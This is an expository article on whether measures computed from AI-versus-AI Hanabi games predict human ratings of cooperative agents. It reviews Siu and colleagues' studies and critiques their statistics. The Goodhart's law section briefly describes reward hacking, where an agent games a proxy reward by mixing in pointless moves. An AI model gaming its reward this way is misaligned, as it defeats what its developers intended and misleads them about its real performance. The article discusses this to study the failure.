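# AI-only measures of behaviour as stand-ins for human preference in training cooperative agents, and how they fail

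## Background: cooperative agents, human feedback and the idea of a proxy

A cooperative agent is a computer program that works with a partner, human or artificial, on a task where they succeed or fail together. Some control robots that share a factory floor with workers, and others play team games. Developers usually train these agents by having them practise with other programs, because practice with people is slow and expensive. An agent trained this way may score well and still be a partner that people dislike.

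One proposed remedy is to look for AI-only measures that predict which agents people will like. An AI-only measure is a number computed from games between AI agents, with no human player or rater. A developer who trains agents to raise such a measure is using it as a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what the developer wants. The main evidence on whether suitable measures exist comes from *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), which uses the card game Hanabi.

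### Policies, rewards and self-play

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In a card game, the agent observes the cards it can see and the moves so far, and its action is its next move. Most recent agents store the policy in a neural network, so their behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers that no programmer sets by hand.

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train an agent's policy. The agent acts, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, such as one point for each card played correctly. Training then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Over many repetitions, it approaches a policy with a high expected total reward. If the developer cares about something the reward leaves out, such as whether the partner enjoys the game, training does not optimise for it.

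Training an agent for a two-player game also requires a partner. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent, and training improves both players' strategies together. If $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the average score when policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ play as a team, self-play searches for the pair that maximizes $J$. This objective has no term for how well either policy plays with any other partner.

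This omission does little harm in chess or Go, two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If self-play reaches an equilibrium in such a game, where neither side can gain by changing only its own play, the resulting strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that cooperative games offer no such guarantee. A policy's performance depends on what its teammate does, and two policies that each play excellently with copies of themselves can play very badly together.

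### Why people cannot supply the reward

The obvious reward for training an agent that people like to work with is their opinion of it. A person would play with the agent and rate it, and training would push the rating up. Siu and colleagues call direct human feedback during training "almost never practical", and the arithmetic supports this.

Bard and colleagues trained one type of Hanabi agent for 100 million turns and another for 20 billion. Two-player games between people last about 65 turns in the records released with *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), so the two runs correspond, very roughly, to 1.5 million and 300 million full-length games. The true counts are probably higher, because beginners lose early. The smaller run took about a week on a single graphics processor, but at five minutes a game it would occupy one human partner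 for about 14 years without a break.

Even modest amounts of human time are hard to get. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges that studies with people are far slower and more expensive than running a fixed benchmark, because they involve steps such as ethics approval, recruitment and coordinating the participants. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 publications on robots that learn from the people they work with, and ten of those studies had fewer than 25 participants. People also adapt to the robot while it adapts to them, so the feedback it learns from keeps shifting.

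The best-known way to stretch a small supply of human judgement comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who considered direct human reward "prohibitively expensive". They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A second neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task was enough for simulated robots and Atari games. But these people only watched short clips. It is harder to judge from outside whether a teammate is trustworthy or easy to understand, and people probably need to play some games with the teammate first.

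Another approach starts from records of human games. Dizdarević and colleagues used 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site to build bots that stand in for people when researchers test an agent. That collection is large for the field, but about a fifteenth the size of the smaller training run above. Few tasks have a hobby community that leaves such records. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, describe both live feedback and large behavioural datasets as often prohibitively expensive. They also say that agents trained purely in simulation adopt arbitrary conventions, and that their play tends to collapse when they are paired with a real person.

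### Conventions

A convention is one of several workable ways for partners to coordinate. For example, people can drive on the left or the right, provided everyone on the road does the same. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out the simplest version, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the game favours A over B, so a player does well only by predicting what the other will choose.

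A convention can exist without anyone negotiating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that one can hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders meeting to agree on the word for a cow. Lewis responded to this puzzle with a theory of convention that requires no agreement, even a tacit one.

Agents in self-play arrive at conventions in much this way. Suppose that early in training, one player's signal happens to come before a useful reply slightly more often than chance. Training makes that reply to the signal more likely. Sending the signal then brings more reward, so training makes the signal more likely too, and after enough games the pairing is fixed. A second training run with different random numbers can produce a different pairing that works equally well.

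*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequence with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, and they earn 0.1 points on average. Suppose instead that one lever is worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1. Strangers who guess among the nine better levers match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can single out, they earn 0.9 every time.

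Self-play never settles on that lever, the one choice a stranger could have anticipated, because two players who learn together can collect a full point by agreeing on any of the other nine. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other training runs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still starts from the tendency of self-play to form arbitrary conventions wherever a task has interchangeable parts.

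### Hanabi

Much of the research on these questions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players work together to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 up to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so they see their partner's hand but never their own.

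On each turn a player makes one move:

- A **hint** names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. It costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- A **discard** throws a card away and recovers a hint token.
- A **play** puts a card on the table. If it is the next card its stack needs, it stays there. Otherwise it is lost, and so is one of the team's three bomb tokens.

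After a discard or a play, the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack also returns a hint token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third bomb token, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one more turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, to a maximum of 25. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules, under which a team that loses all three bombs scores zero. Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points, so average scores from different papers are not always comparable.

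Players may not talk, and Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, up to 17 that it recovers by discarding, and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams give hints that convey more than their literal content.

An example adapted from *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) shows how. Ruth and Sam have played the red 1 and the blue 1, and the other three stacks are empty. Ruth sees that Sam's leftmost card is a red 2 and that it is his only 2. She spends a token to tell him that his leftmost card is a 2. Taken literally, the hint does not justify playing the card, because only a red or blue 2 would fit. If Sam has seen no other 2s, only four of the ten in the deck are red or blue,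 so he would have a 60% chance of losing a bomb.

Sam asks himself why Ruth used up a hint on that card then. If the card were useless for now, she would have had better things to tell him. He concludes that he can play it, even though the hint was only about its number. He plays it, and the red stack grows.

The exchange fails if Sam learned the game in a group where such a hint means "keep this card for later". He then keeps the red 2 and may discard a card that Ruth was counting on. Both players have acted sensibly given how they each understand the hint, but the team has one fewer token.

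A newcomer could work out the rationale for Ruth's convention, but conventions from self-play often have none. Because the five colours are interchangeable, a code that gives each colour its own meaning (for example, red means "play your first card" and blue means "play your second") has 120 equivalent versions, and a training run can settle on any of them. Hu and colleagues found that one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run of the same method took that hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained this way averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

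Siu and colleagues chose Hanabi because players have no voice, face or text to react to. They judge a partner mostly by the partner's moves, so any link between patterns of play and human liking should be easier to find in Hanabi than elsewhere. Researchers still use the game to test newer kinds of AI, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests 17 large language models on it.

### The proposal, and Goodhart's law

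The proposal that Siu and colleagues put forward has three steps.

1. Have many AI agents play with each other, and compute measures of each agent's behaviour from the records. Candidates include its scores with various partners, the variety of its actions, how far its moves depend on its partner's, and how often it makes plainly bad moves.
2. Have people play with some of the same agents and rate them, and find out which measures predict the ratings.
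3. Reward new agents, during training, for doing well on the measures that did.

People are needed only once, for the second step. After that, a computer can calculate the reward for the millions of games that training may take. Siu and colleagues carried out the first two steps and left the third as a long-term aim. They trained no agent on the measures, so their results are correlations across agents that other researchers had built for other purposes.

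This matters because a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A correlation between a measure and how much people like an agent comes from agents that nobody built to score well on that measure. Training on the measure produces new agents that score well in whatever way is easiest, which may not involve anything people like.

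A proxy can fail in two separate ways. First, an agent may game it during training, a form of reward hacking. For example, an agent rewarded for varied play may learn to mix in pointless moves. Second, a high score may not carry over to people, even if the reward has no loopholes. An agent may score highly by playing very well with AI partners that share its conventions, then baffle a person who does not share them.

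Christiano and colleagues also used a proxy as their reward, which was a network's predictions of human judgement. They partly protected it against gaming by asking people for new comparisons while the agent trained, and found that this stopped the agent from exploiting the network's mistakes. A reward made only of AI-only measures lacks this correction because it is meant to keep people out of training. Unless the developer brings people back in partway through, nobody will notice that something has gone wrong until someone plays with the finished agent.

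## How the link between AI-only measures and human ratings was tested

The most familiar AI-only measure is the score an agent earns with other AI agents. In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced a training method called Other-Play and judged it by cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. They described cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human players. By that measure, Other-Play was the best Hanabi agent of its time. In 2021, a group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people rate it.

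### Other-Play against SmartBot

Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. After each game they rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel comfortable playing with this agent". At the end they compared the two agents directly.

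The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play than with SmartBot and to prefer it. There was no detectable difference in scores between the two agents (p = 0.709, meaning that two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large about 71% of the time). Yet participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions asking which agent was better in some respect, including trust, reliability and skill at Hanabi. They were split only on which agent took more mental effort. Some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it.

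Three participants scored 24 out of a possible 25 at least once with Other-Play, and one of them totalled 70 points over three games with it, compared with 35 with SmartBot. Yet when asked which agent they preferred, all three chose the most extreme answer in favour of SmartBot.

The ten participants who rated their own experience with the game at 5 or below on a seven-point scale gave the two agents similar marks after each game. The 19 who rated themselves higher gave SmartBot about the same marks as the first group did, but they marked Other-Play much lower. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, the rule-based agent, but the paper's group averages do not support so strong a claim. One participant quoted in the article thought SmartBot "dumb but workable", and felt that Other-Play understood the rules but did not move like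 part of a team.

Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play is poorly suited to human partners. The method prepares an agent for partners who have also trained to coordinate with strangers, but human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before playing and discuss the game afterwards. Some Other-Play agents also hint a colour to mean "discard your fifth card", a convention that a person could learn only by watching many games.

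The experiment is good evidence that a high score, even with human partners, does not make people like playing with an agent, but it cannot show what does. SmartBot and Other-Play differ in many ways, and with only two agents, any measure on which they differ will appear to explain why people preferred one of them. Finding out which measures matter requires comparing more agents.

### The agents in the 2025 study

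Siu and colleagues' 2025 study used publicly available Hanabi agents: five that follow written rules, one that searches ahead, and several families trained by reinforcement learning. Every pairing of agents played 125 two-player games, from which the researchers computed ten AI-only measures for each agent. Agents that imitate human play had not been released by their developers, so the results do not cover the agents people would probably find most familiar.

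Testing the whole collection with people would have taken too many games. The researchers picked eight agents that differed widely on the measures.

Three of the eight agents follow written rules. RandomBot picks legal moves at random and serves as an extreme case. HolmesBot hints about playable and valuable cards, works out what it can about its own hand, and will risk bomb tokens. SmartBot uses common human conventions and prefers to play cards that its partner does not realise it has identified.

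The other five learned to play. Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself while shuffling the interchangeable parts of the game, such as the five colours, between the two. A code in which a red hint means "play your first card" then stops working, because one player's red may be the other's blue. Hu, Lerer and colleagues note in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) that the shuffling does not prevent every arbitrary code, because Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently settle on number hints as the signal to play a card. Any-Play (Lucas and Allen, 2022) adds a training reward for diverse behaviour to prepare an agent for a wider range of partners. The versions of Other-Play and Any-Play in the human experiment were also trained to predict which of their cards they could play or safely discard.

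The remaining three agents come from Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues designed to prevent arbitrary conventions from forming. OBL uses one assumption for interpreting a partner's past moves and another for planning ahead. At level 1, the agent interprets past moves as if the partner had made them at random, so it learns from a hint that a card is green only that the card is green. But when it plans ahead, it assumes that both players will use such literal information well, so it still learns to give helpful hints.

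A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, it infers that the partner probably has private information against that move. Each higher level interprets moves as if an agent one level below had made them. In theory, separate training runs from the same starting point all arrive at the same policy, so an unfamiliar partner has no arbitrary choices to guess. The 2025 study used levels 1, 2 and 4.

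Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between OBL and self-play with a game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code, but its meaning varies between training runs, so a pair of agents from different runs gains 10 points about half the time and loses 10 otherwise. OBL agents remove the barrier and score 5 points every time.

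In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues paired their agents with a bot trained on records of human games. Other-Play averaged 8.55 points with the bot, OBL level 1 averaged 13.56 and OBL level 4 averaged 16.76. These scores suggested that people would find the OBL agents easier to play with.

### What the participants did

The analysis covers 241 people recruited through an MIT subject pool and university mailing lists. Most were newer to Hanabi than the 2021 participants, and only 93 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more. Everyone watched an explanation of the rules and answered questions about sample positions, and the researchers turned away people who got too many wrong.

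Each person then played four games with one agent and four with another. The software chose the agents and their order at random, and participants knew them only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". The first game with each agent was practice, and the researchers analysed the other three. Participants received a $5 gift card plus a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a partner who scored well.

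After each block of four games, participants responded to eight statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers added up the answers to six of them to get a teamwork rating. The six statements were:

- The bot and I have good teamwork.
- I understand the bot's intentions.
- The bot understands my intentions.
- I trust the bot to do the right thing.
- The bot is predictable.
- The team would perform well in a future game.

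Siu and colleagues give the range of this rating as 0 to 35, but six seven-point answers should run from 0 to 36 or from 6 to 42, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. The error does not affect the correlations. The wording of the statements matters more, because none of them covers whether the participant enjoyed the games or would choose this partner again. Participants did answer a question about preference when they compared their two agents at the end of the session, but the main analysis uses the teamwork rating. Three of the six statements concern predictability or understanding each other's intentions, which favours an agent whose hints are meant literally.

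The game screen also had a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which recorded reactions to single moves, while the questionnaire covered a whole block of games. Participants could press the button whenever they found a move questionable, and they knew that it would not change the agent's behaviour. The researchers gave no examples of questionable moves, to avoid influencing them.

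As expected, people rated RandomBot lowest. Other-Play and Any-Play also received low ratings, although they scored best in the pool when paired with agents made by other methods. The OBL agents received some of the highest ratings. This answered a question left open in 2021 by showing that people can prefer a learned agent to one that follows written rules.

SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings this time. Siu and colleagues regard this as largely in line with their 2021 result, although participants then clearly favoured SmartBot. The difference in experience may explain the change, since the novices in 2021 also rated the two agents about equally.

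### The correlations

The researchers fitted a regression line for each measure to predict the teamwork rating from that measure alone. The correlation $r$ describes how closely the ratings follow the line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and its square is the share of the variation in ratings that the line accounts for.

Running many tests will produce some positive results by chance. To allow for this, the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 18 and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00278.

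The measures fall into three groups:

- **Scores.** These come from self-play, from games with agents trained separately by the same method (intra-algorithm cross-play), and from games with agents made by different methods (inter-algorithm cross-play).
- **Information measures.** Action entropy is higher the more evenly an agent spreads its play over the possible actions. Action-response entropy does the same for pairs made of a partner's action and the agent's reply. Instantaneous coordination captures how much one player's action reveals about the partner's next action. Context independence captures how nearly each action stands for one fixed concept whatever the situation.
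- **Plainly good and bad moves.** These are the frequencies with which an agent discards a card it knows to be playable, plays a card it knows to be unplayable, or plays a card it knows to be playable.

The researchers also tested the score people earned with the agent as a baseline. They report every correlation with and without RandomBot because it is an outlier on many of the measures.

| Measure | $r$ with RandomBot | $r$ without RandomBot |
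|---|---|---|
| Score with human partners (baseline) | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Intra-algorithm cross-play score | – | 0.234 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play score | 0.370 | 0.047* |
| Action entropy | −0.086* | 0.301 |
| Action-response entropy | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.517† | 0.332† |
| Context independence | −0.028* | −0.218 |
| Discards a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
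| Plays a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058* |
| Plays a card known to be playable | 0.421 | 0.166 |

\* Not significant at the 0.00278 threshold.
† From a curve instead of a straight line, with no p-value.

For action-response entropy without RandomBot, the paper's main table lists 0.233 but its appendix lists 0.322. The slope in the main table is consistent with 0.233, so the appendix figure is probably wrong. If 0.322 were correct, this measure would rank just behind instantaneous coordination.

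RandomBot strongly affects the results. It averages about 1 point in self-play, while the other seven agents average between 20.7 and 24.2. A line fitted through all eight agents therefore mostly reflects people's dislike of a partner that moves at random. Without RandomBot, the correlation between self-play score and human ratings falls from 0.447 to 0.168. The correlation for action entropy rises from slightly negative to 0.301, because RandomBot had the most varied play and the lowest ratings. Developers don't need a measure to rule out an agent like RandomBot, so the right-hand column is the better guide for them.

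The correlations in that column are small. The largest, 0.332, corresponds to about 11% of the variation in ratings, and the correlation for action entropy, 0.301, corresponds to about 9%.

The score that people earned with an agent had a correlation of only 0.203 with their rating of it, explaining about 4% of the variance, even though participants were paid for their points. Siu and colleagues call this perhaps their most surprising result. They conclude that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its human rating better than its average score with people does. But when RandomBot is excluded, this holds for only one of the three AI-only scores, intra-algorithm cross-play. That correlation comes from just five agents, because HolmesBot and SmartBot have no separately trained versions.

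The comparison is also uneven. The reported slope and correlation imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of roughly 7.5 points even without RandomBot. The averages of seven agents could hardly differ by that much, so the regression probably used each participant's own average over three games. That average depends heavily on the cards and the participant's skill, while a self-play score comes from many games. Averaging each agent's score over all its human partners might have predicted the ratings better.

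### Hundreds of ratings, but only eight agents

The low p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. They match what a simple regression would produce if it treated every rating as an independent observation, even though each participant gave two. For example, a correlation of −0.086 with a p-value of 0.060 implies about 480 observations, which is close to the 482 ratings given by the 241 participants.

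About 60 people rated each agent on average, but each AI-only measure has only one value per agent, so all of an agent's ratings are paired with the same value of action entropy. This is like testing whether students prefer tall teachers by asking hundreds of students about only seven teachers. If the two tallest teachers also happen to be the kindest, finding out which quality matters would take more teachers, however many students are asked.

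A stricter analysis would average the ratings for each agent and correlate the averages with the measure. With seven agents, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual p = 0.05, and 0.9 to meet the study's own threshold of 0.00278. For intra-algorithm cross-play, with five agents, it would have to exceed about 0.88 even at p = 0.05.

These figures do not bear direct comparison with the ones in the table, because disagreement between raters pulls the table's correlations down. Two people can play with the same agent and rate it very differently, and no measure with a single value per agent can account for that. The relationship is

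$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{agents}} \times \eta$$

where $r_{\text{pooled}}$ is the correlation across all ratings and $r_{\text{agents}}$ is the correlation across the agents' average ratings, with each agent weighted by its number of ratings. The square of $\eta$ is the share of all variation in ratings that comes from differences between agents.

If differences between agents accounted for 16% of the variation, $\eta$ would be 0.4, and the correlation of 0.301 for action entropy would correspond to an agent-level correlation of about 0.75, at the edge of significance. The published correlations don't determine $\eta$, but they set a minimum. The curve for instantaneous coordination also has one value per agent and reaches 0.332, so $\eta$ must be at least that large if that figure has its usual meaning. The agent-level correlation for action entropy can then be at most about 0.91.

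So the link between a measure and an agent's average human rating may be much stronger than it appears in the table, or the apparent link may be a coincidence among seven agents. This agent-level link is what matters to a developer choosing between agents, and it remains very uncertain after this study.

### The Off-Belief Learning family

The small number of agents is more of a problem because some of them are related. Three of the seven that remain without RandomBot are versions of OBL, and all four information measures completely separate these three from the other four.

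| Agent | Action entropy | Action-response entropy | Instantaneous coordination | Context independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 2.760 | 4.763 | 0.163 | 0.103 |
| OBL level 2 | 2.821 | 4.736 | 0.271 | 0.104 |
| OBL level 4 | 2.800 | 4.727 | 0.329 | 0.103 |
| Other-Play | 2.737 | 4.688 | 0.357 | 0.105 |
| SmartBot | 2.727 | 4.636 | 0.370 | 0.105 |
| Any-Play | 2.653 | 4.579 | 0.442 | 0.107 |
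| HolmesBot | 2.560 | 4.271 | 0.450 | 0.118 |

The OBL agents have the three highest values in both entropy columns and the three lowest in the other two. People also gave OBL agents some of the highest ratings. Any measure that sets the OBL family apart will therefore tend to correlate with the ratings, whether or not people care about what it measures. Across these seven agents, a yes-or-no label for whether an agent is OBL correlates at about 0.74 with action entropy and about −0.80 with instantaneous coordination.

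People may have liked the OBL agents because their hints are easy to understand, which none of the four measures captures. Hu and colleagues found that OBL level 1 knows both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it plays, a much higher share than for the other agents they examined. A participant who gives such an agent a plain hint can see it use the information. That would directly raise scores on the questions about intentions and predictability. The high action entropy might be a side effect of the training that nobody noticed.

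Inter-algorithm cross-play ranks the OBL agents in the middle of the group, below Other-Play and Any-Play but above SmartBot and HolmesBot, and its correlation with the ratings is close to zero. Self-play scores do not set the OBL agents apart either, since OBL level 1 scores lower than every other agent in the table except HolmesBot. This pattern would be expected if the ratings mostly reflected a liking for OBL, but also if people liked OBL because of its varied play, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from these data.

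HolmesBot also has a large influence. Its context independence is 0.118, while the other six agents score between 0.103 and 0.107. It accounts for about 80% of the variance in context independence across the seven agents, and nearly three quarters of the variance in action-response entropy. Siu and colleagues suspect that HolmesBot's action-response entropy is low because it loses many games early and so meets fewer kinds of situation. If so, the correlation between action-response entropy and the ratings may arise partly because people dislike short, losing games.

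An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one behaviour at a time. For example, researchers could train several OBL agents that interpret hints the same way but differ in action entropy (how varied their actions are), then have people rate them. They could also look for agents from other families with equally high action entropy. If people did not like those agents any better than less varied agents from the same family, action entropy would be a poor target for training.

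Siu and colleagues point out that high ratings and good AI-only measures in the same OBL agents do not prove a correlation between the two, which is why they ran the regressions. But the regressions use the same few agents, so the problem remains. They also write at one point that an increase in one kind of bad move "causes" the rating to drop. The design cannot show that, because nobody varied the frequency of such moves while keeping the rest of an agent's play the same.

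They call the measures' predictive power "weak-to-moderate". They argue that if no measure predicts ratings strongly even in Hanabi, where players have little besides moves to judge a partner by, researchers are unlikely to find a general-purpose reward for training agents that people like in less restricted settings. They still recommend a reward that combines several measures.

Siu and colleagues also doubt that the information measures would relate to ratings in the same way in other tasks. People may like varied play in Hanabi, where a partner who discarded on every turn would be useless, but on a production line they may want a partner that repeats the same action. Siu and colleagues are more hopeful that scores and the frequencies of plainly good and bad moves would carry over.

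The agents themselves are another limit, since the newest of the eight dates from 2022.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) pairs each of two agents, OBL level 4 and a policy generated by the language model Claude Fable, with a bot that follows conventions common among human players. OBL level 4 averaged 5.19 points with this bot, and the Claude Fable policy averaged 14.87. When Claude Fable received a description of the conventions, its average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot earns with a copy of itself. None of the eight agents in the 2025 study can take such instructions. For an agent that can, measures such as action entropy may vary with the instructions, so a single value per agent would no longer describe how it plays.

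## Scores earned with other AI agents

The oldest AI-only measure is the score a team earns when no person is playing. It has three versions, which differ in where the agent's partner comes from, and researchers have used each to estimate how well an agent would do with people.

### The three scores

*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) defines the scores for a training method, because one method can produce many different agents. Each training run starts from a different random seed and may end with different conventions. Let $\Pi_\alpha$ be the range of policies that a method $\alpha$ can produce, let $V(\pi, \pi')$ be the average score when policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ play as a team, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote an average over the policies listed beneath it.

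The self-play score is what an agent earns with a copy of itself:

$$J_{\text{self}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi_\alpha}\,V(\pi, \pi)$$

A high self-play score shows that an agent plays well with a partner that shares all its conventions. A private code raises this score as much as good play does. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early learned agent that scored over 20 points in self-play but close to zero with separately trained versions of itself.

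Intra-algorithm cross-play takes the two partners from separate training runs of the same method:

$$J_{\text{intra}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\, \pi' \sim \Pi_\alpha}\,V(\pi, \pi')$$

Hu and colleagues judged Other-Play by this score. They reasoned that if agents from two runs of the same method cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with an agent from another method, let alone with a person.

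They also ran a small test in which twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three bombs in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three bombs in 85% of games. Self-play scores could not have predicted this difference, because both kinds of agent average about 24 points with copies of themselves. Cross-play scores ranked the two correctly, but only narrowly. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, and Other-Play averaged 22.07 across a more varied set of networks.

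Inter-algorithm cross-play takes the partner from a different method altogether:

$$J_{\text{inter}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi_\alpha,\ \pi' \sim \Pi_\beta,\ \beta \in \mathcal{C} \setminus \alpha}\,V(\pi, \pi')$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all methods, and $\mathcal{C} \setminus \alpha$ is that set without $\alpha$. In practice, researchers have to replace $\mathcal{C}$ with whatever agents are available to them.

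Lucas and Allen proposed scoring an agent with partners trained by other methods after the 2021 experiment in which people disliked Other-Play despite its excellent intra-algorithm cross-play. Such partners seemed a more realistic test because a person has not trained by the agent's method either. According to an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the researchers regarded this score as the best predictor of how an agent would perform with people, but the article also calls the score's link to human preference "still a hypothesis".

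The three scores can rank the same methods very differently. Lucas and Allen had 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods play almost 41 million games. OBL came first in self-play and in intra-algorithm cross-play, with 24.2 points in both, but last in inter-algorithm cross-play, with 5.2. The better of two Any-Play versions averaged 22.5 in self-play but led inter-algorithm cross-play with 14.2. Across the nine methods, inter-algorithm cross-play had a correlation of −0.23 with self-play and 0.24 with intra-algorithm cross-play. Nine methods are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, but a developer cannot substitute one score for another.

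### How the scores compare with human ratings

In the 2025 Hanabi study, self-play score had a correlation of 0.168 with the teamwork rating once Siu and colleagues excluded RandomBot. The correlation is weak partly because five of the seven remaining agents had similar scores, averaging between 23.1 and 24.2 out of 25. With 125 games per pairing, the averages for Any-Play, SmartBot and OBL level 2 are too close to rank reliably. Yet ratings of the agents near the top of the score range covered almost the whole rating scale.

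This ceiling also limits what a developer could gain by training for a higher score. The fitted line rises by about one rating point for each extra point in self-play. The best agent, OBL level 4, already averaged 24.17, so even a perfect score would add less than one point, while the ratings span more than 30. The line for intra-algorithm cross-play is steeper, at 1.65 rating points per game point, with a correlation of 0.234, but the best agent is again about one point from the maximum.

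The seven agents' inter-algorithm cross-play scores ranged from 6.2 to 16.4, so this measure does not have a ceiling problem, but its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.047. People gave low ratings to the two top scorers, Other-Play (16.40) and Any-Play (16.13). They also scored fewer points with these two than with the OBL agents, so the low ratings were not just a matter of taste.

A correlation near zero means that a straight line fits badly, so the score may still carry some information. Siu and colleagues observe that ratings drop only for the agents with the highest inter-algorithm scores. A very low score may therefore still be a bad sign, even though a very high one did not predict good ratings in this study.

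### The choice of partners

An inter-algorithm score depends on the pool of partners as well as on the agent. If a share $w_k$ of the pool consists of partners of type $k$, and agent $i$ averages $V_{ik}$ points with them, its score is

$$\sum_k w_k V_{ik}$$

Suppose a team earns 24 points if both partners use the same convention, X or Y, and 4 points otherwise. In a pool of eight X partners and two Y partners, an agent that uses X averages 20 points and an agent that uses Y averages 8. With two X partners and eight Y partners, these averages swap, although neither agent has changed. If most people use Y, a developer who relies on scores from the first pool will choose the agent that does worse with people.

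Real pools differ enough to affect agents' scores. OBL level 5 averaged 5.2 points in the 2022 pool, and OBL level 4 averaged 13.5 in the 2025 pool. The difference in level probably explains little of that gap. The 2025 pool contained several levels of OBL and programs with hand-written rules, whereas the other methods in the 2022 pool were all related to the same few learning algorithms. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools are not comparable and that a pool can favour one class of methods.

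Any-Play's developers drew 104 agents for their pool from earlier work, and 74 of these used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the training technique on which Any-Play is also built. They doubt that this helped Any-Play, because plain SAD agents scored worse than two simpler kinds of agent when paired with agents trained by other methods. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a method built on SAD may still learn to accommodate partners that play like SAD agents.

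To reduce the bias, Lucas and Allen also calculated a score using only agents from three methods not designed for play with unfamiliar partners. Any-Play again scored highest, with 7.4 points, and OBL again scored lowest, with 1.0. People in the 2025 study rated OBL above Any-Play. Changing the pool did not help because neither pool contained partners that resembled people.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool could have produced a stronger or weaker correlation in their study too. Choosing the pool after seeing the ratings would be cherry-picking, and they know of no principled way to choose it beforehand. The problem would be worse in training. Rewarding an agent for its inter-algorithm score encourages it to learn the conventions of its pool, and if people use none of them, the score can keep rising without the agent becoming any easier for a person to play with.

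### High cross-play without human conventions

A direct test of whether cross-play predicts how well agents work with people would need many agents and many people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Chirra and colleagues, comes closer than earlier work by using bots trained on records of human games. The paper uses "IXP", short for "inter-seed cross-play", to mean intra-algorithm cross-play, which pairs different seeds of one method. This differs from the inter-algorithm cross-play that Lucas and Allen defined.

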